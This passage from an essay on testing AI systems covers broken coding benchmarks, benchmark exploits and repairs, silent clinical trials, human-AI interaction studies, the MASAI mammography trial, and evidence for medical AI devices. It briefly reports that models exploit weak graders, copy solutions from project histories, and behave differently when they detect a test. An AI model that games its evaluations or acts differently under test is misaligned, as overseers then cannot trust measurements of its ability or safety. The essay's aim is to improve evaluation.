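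Faulty grading can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an older test. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem.

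Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct repair could fail. OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems do show that at least 16% of the full set is faulty. The original three experts had missed all of them.

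OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some official solutions or problem descriptions, so the models had probably seen them in training. Memorised answers raise scores while the faulty tests lower them, and nobody knows the net effect.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, the data company that built it, had its experts clarify vague tasks before release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

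The best reported score on this benchmark was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests accept incomplete repairs. People did not review the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the number of broken tasks could be higher.

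OpenAI has a stake in these audits because faulty tests help excuse its models' failures. But the problems are public, so others can check them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another outside group, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

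Expert audits of this kind are expensive. OpenAI's second audit needed at least 1,430 reviews, five for each of 286 tasks. Automated tools such as *TestJack* (2026), which writes extra tests for code that has already passed, may lower the cost. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) recommends repeating audits after a benchmark's release, because tasks that depend on outside services can change.

### Testing again after a correction

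Repairs often stop only the attack that revealed the problem. After one round of repairs, BenchJack's original attacks almost always failed. But when Wang, Li and colleagues ran the tool again, only four benchmarks had lost more than half of their exploitable tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because the model and the grader still shared an environment. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them, though a different tool might still find exploits in those two.

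Consistency checks have the same weakness, because a system can improve on one check without improving on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to satisfy particular checks and found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy.

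A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some attackers and checks away from the people who make the corrections, then using them only on the corrected version. This does not help if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, as some language models do, because a good result may then not carry over to ordinary use.

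## Trials under real conditions before release

Attack searches and consistency checks use prepared cases. A developer can also test a system on the cases it will handle in use, before anyone depends on its answers. Medicine has a well-developed series of steps for such trials, and the later steps usually take longer and involve more patients.

| Step | What the testers do | Flaw that first becomes visible |
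|---|---|---|
| Internal test set | Score the system on held-back cases from the source of its training data | Memorised training cases |
| External validation | Score it on data from places that supplied no training data | Shortcuts tied to one hospital or machine |
| Silent trial | Run it on live cases without acting on its outputs | Faults in the live data, recent changes in the patients |
| Limited release with monitoring | Let a few sites use it and track the results | Users' mistakes, over-reliance, loss of skill |
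| Randomised trial | Assign people by chance to care with or without it | An accurate system that does not help |

Some products reach users before external validation. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was already in wide use when outside researchers tested it. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives its AUC as 0.63, where 0.5 would be guessing. External validation can use past records, so a test like this could have come before the first sale.

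### A silent trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that uses ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict whether a blockage will need surgery. A reliable prediction could spare some infants invasive tests.

A model for detecting obstructed kidneys had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. It caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others. From August to December 2020, the team ran it on 523 kidneys from 150 patients, whose doctors worked as usual without seeing its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50. The model labeled every kidney obstructed, so it caught all the obstructed ones but cleared none of the others.

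The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the original pictures to PNG in the new ones. When the team converted the new pictures to JPEG before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

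Misreading a scan because of its file format was a serious flaw, since a doctor would be unlikely to make that mistake. Doctors were not yet using the model to guide anyone's care. External validation might have missed the flaw, because another hospital could have supplied JPEGs prepared in the same way.

The team then retrained the model on both sets of pictures and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUC was 0.91, and the model detected 97% of the obstructed kidneys but correctly cleared only 54% of the others. Since only 75 kidneys were obstructed, about four in five of its warnings would have been false alarms. It detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but a model that misses a third of such cases would still detect six in a row about 9% of the time.

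McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major knowledge gap. Hospitals also have little guidance on how to collect this evidence. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. Readers therefore learn little from a hospital's statement that its system passed a silent trial unless the hospital also describes the trial.

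A silent trial can reveal bad data or a change in the patient population, but it can't show whether the system helps, because nobody acts on the outputs. *TRIAGE* points out that testing this requires a study in which staff use the outputs and researchers measure how decisions and patients' health change.

### Accurate models and their users

A language model's answers depend on what people type, so a good score for the model alone can mislead even if the test is sound. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared how models did alone and with users on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They asked GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, each question 50 times. In the main study, 650 paid workers answered some questions alone and others in conversation with one of the models, earning ten cents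 for each right answer.

On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. A buyer who looked only at the 25-point lead would overestimate how much more GPT-4o helps its users than Llama does.

Chang and colleagues also examined the questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself. In more than 300 conversations about them, the person ended with a wrong answer. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message did not closely repeat the question. People often asked a related question instead, or left out information that the model needed.

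Recruiting people is expensive, so a developer might have a second language model play the user. The table shows how well several methods predicted real users' accuracy across questions, measured by correlation, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, earlier design | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Simulated user, new design, no extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
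| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Neither untrained simulator was clearly better than testing the model alone, and for Llama both were worse. Before training, the new simulator rarely made human mistakes, so it got far too many questions right. Training it on real conversations helped, but the researchers then tested it with the same two models that appeared in those conversations, so it may do worse with a new model.

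Paid workers answering exam questions may behave differently from people with a problem of their own, and both models are now old. But the gap also appeared among doctors. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases. Doctors who could use it scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own score was therefore a poor guide to how much it would help these doctors, though one trial of an old model cannot settle whether doctors benefit from newer ones.

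### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a program together with the doctors who use it. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

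At least one radiologist therefore read every examination. MASAI compared radiologists who had the program with radiologists who did not, so it cannot show whether the program alone outperforms a radiologist. Gommers said the results do not support replacing health professionals, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which also gives the counts below.

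| | With the program | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no other screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new method "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of the standard method. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new method narrowly met the criterion.

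ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction caused by the program. The trial does not establish this, because chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers (p = 0.41). Confirming a true reduction of that size, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 1.1 million women.

The higher share of cancers found at screening has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031) but is harder to interpret. Random assignment should give two groups of this size similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard screening group. Some of the extra 65 are probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round. Others may never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

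Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes. That fits earlier detection but does not rule out overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two, because if the program finds cancers earlier, the women in its group should have fewer left to find.

The clearest benefit is that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without missing noticeably more cancers. The result comes from one country, one program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so hospitals elsewhere have reason to check their own results.

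In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive results on the main outcome in 70 of 86 published trials of medical AI (81%). This high rate may partly reflect which systems researchers choose to test and which results they publish.

### How many medical devices have had a trial

Windecker and colleagues looked for clinical studies in the FDA's public documents on 903 AI devices, up to August 2024.

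| Evidence reported | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 12 | 1.3% |
| Prospective study without random assignment | 41 | 4.5% |
| Retrospective study, using past cases | 193 | 21.4% |
| Clinical study, design not stated | 259 | 28.7% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 24.1% |
| Not clear whether there was a study | 180 | 19.9% |

Clinical studies were reported for 505 of the devices (56%). At least 2% of those 505 had a randomised trial, and the share may be higher because some of the 259 studies with no stated design may have been randomised. The documents date from when the FDA authorised each device, so they leave out later trials. Devices without a reported study tend to be recalled more often, although differences in hardware may explain much of that link.

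*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* links only 34 of the AI medical devices listed by 5 December 2025 to registered trials, and only three to trials whose main outcome was something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or ability to function.

Part of the difference comes from the method. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and checked them by hand. They also searched a database of medical papers for device names and words such as "mortality". A university's trial of a product could easily be missing from the 34 if the FDA page did not cite it. An ordinary study of past scans usually has no registration number. The three exclude trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome.

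The abstract also describes all 34 as prospective trials, but the paper's own table classes four as retrospective. The figure of three is therefore best read as the number of devices whose outcome trials were easy to trace in public records. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the devices. Some devices, such as a program that only sharpens an image, may not need an outcome trial.

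### Time, patients and changing software

Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment in MASAI and the final results. By then, many Swedish regions had begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University. They could draw on a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, published in 2023, but the effect on interval cancers was not yet known when they started.

The program had also changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers the two were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A comparison like this is a quick way to check whether an update has made a program worse, but it cannot show how radiologists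 will respond to the new scores.

Smaller trials are possible when the outcome is common or when researchers measure only accuracy. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a program working without a specialist caught 87.2% of cases of eye disease and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of healthy eyes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* proposes prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials of at least 2,000. A trial of 2,000 could detect a fall in hospital readmissions from 15% to 10%, but in breast screening it would record only three or four interval cancers.

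Waiting for a trial also has a cost if the system is already better than people on average. Suppose that a sound program would prevent 100 errors a month and that a trial takes 24 months. There is a 20% chance that the program has a serious flaw, which the trial would catch and which would cause 500 extra errors a month in use. On average, waiting for the trial then costs

0.8 × 100 × 24 = 1,920 errors

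If the developer releases the program at once and monitoring catches the flaw after three months, the expected number of errors from the flaw is 0.2 × 500 × 3 = 300. If nobody notices the flaw for 24 months, it is 2,400. Early release is better in this example only if monitoring works quickly. Counting all errors as equally bad makes early release look better than it is if the flaw's errors are more harmful than those the program prevents.

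The argument for skipping a trial also depends on the average benefit being real. For Waymo's cars, the evidence of fewer injury crashes comes from public roads, and it supports continued service with close monitoring. For a chatbot that has outscored doctors only on written cases, the benefit to patients is still a guess, so the argument is much weaker.

Monitoring may not be quick in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, change or retire their models. Outsiders' cameras, as well as Waymo's own monitoring, showed that its fix had not ended the school-bus violations.

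A developer can reduce the trade-off between speed and evidence by running the release as a trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites get the system, but in random order, so the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Sánchez cites one such trial in stroke care. This design suits systems that already look good in a silent trial, because every site will eventually use them.

### Failures that a trial would probably miss

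Even very large trials provide little evidence about rare harms. Suppose a screening program seriously harmed one woman in 100,000. Among the 53,043 women in MASAI's program group, the chance of even one case would be only about 41%, and doctors might not connect it with the program. If the harm also occurred without the program, a trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to show that the program had doubled the rate from one to two in 100,000.

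Testing self-driving cars raises a similar problem. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a new self-driving car would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A hundred test cars each driving 300 miles a day would take almost 16 months to cover that distance. Any important software change during that time would weaken the result.

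Some faults are introduced after release. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came with a later software update, and only another test of the updated version could have caught it in advance.

Ordinary use also reveals little about what a determined opponent could do. KataGo's ordinary users apparently never found the ring attack, so a trial with similar players would probably have missed it too.

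Other harms take longer to develop than most trials last. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a trial that measured only their performance with AI assistance would not have detected it.
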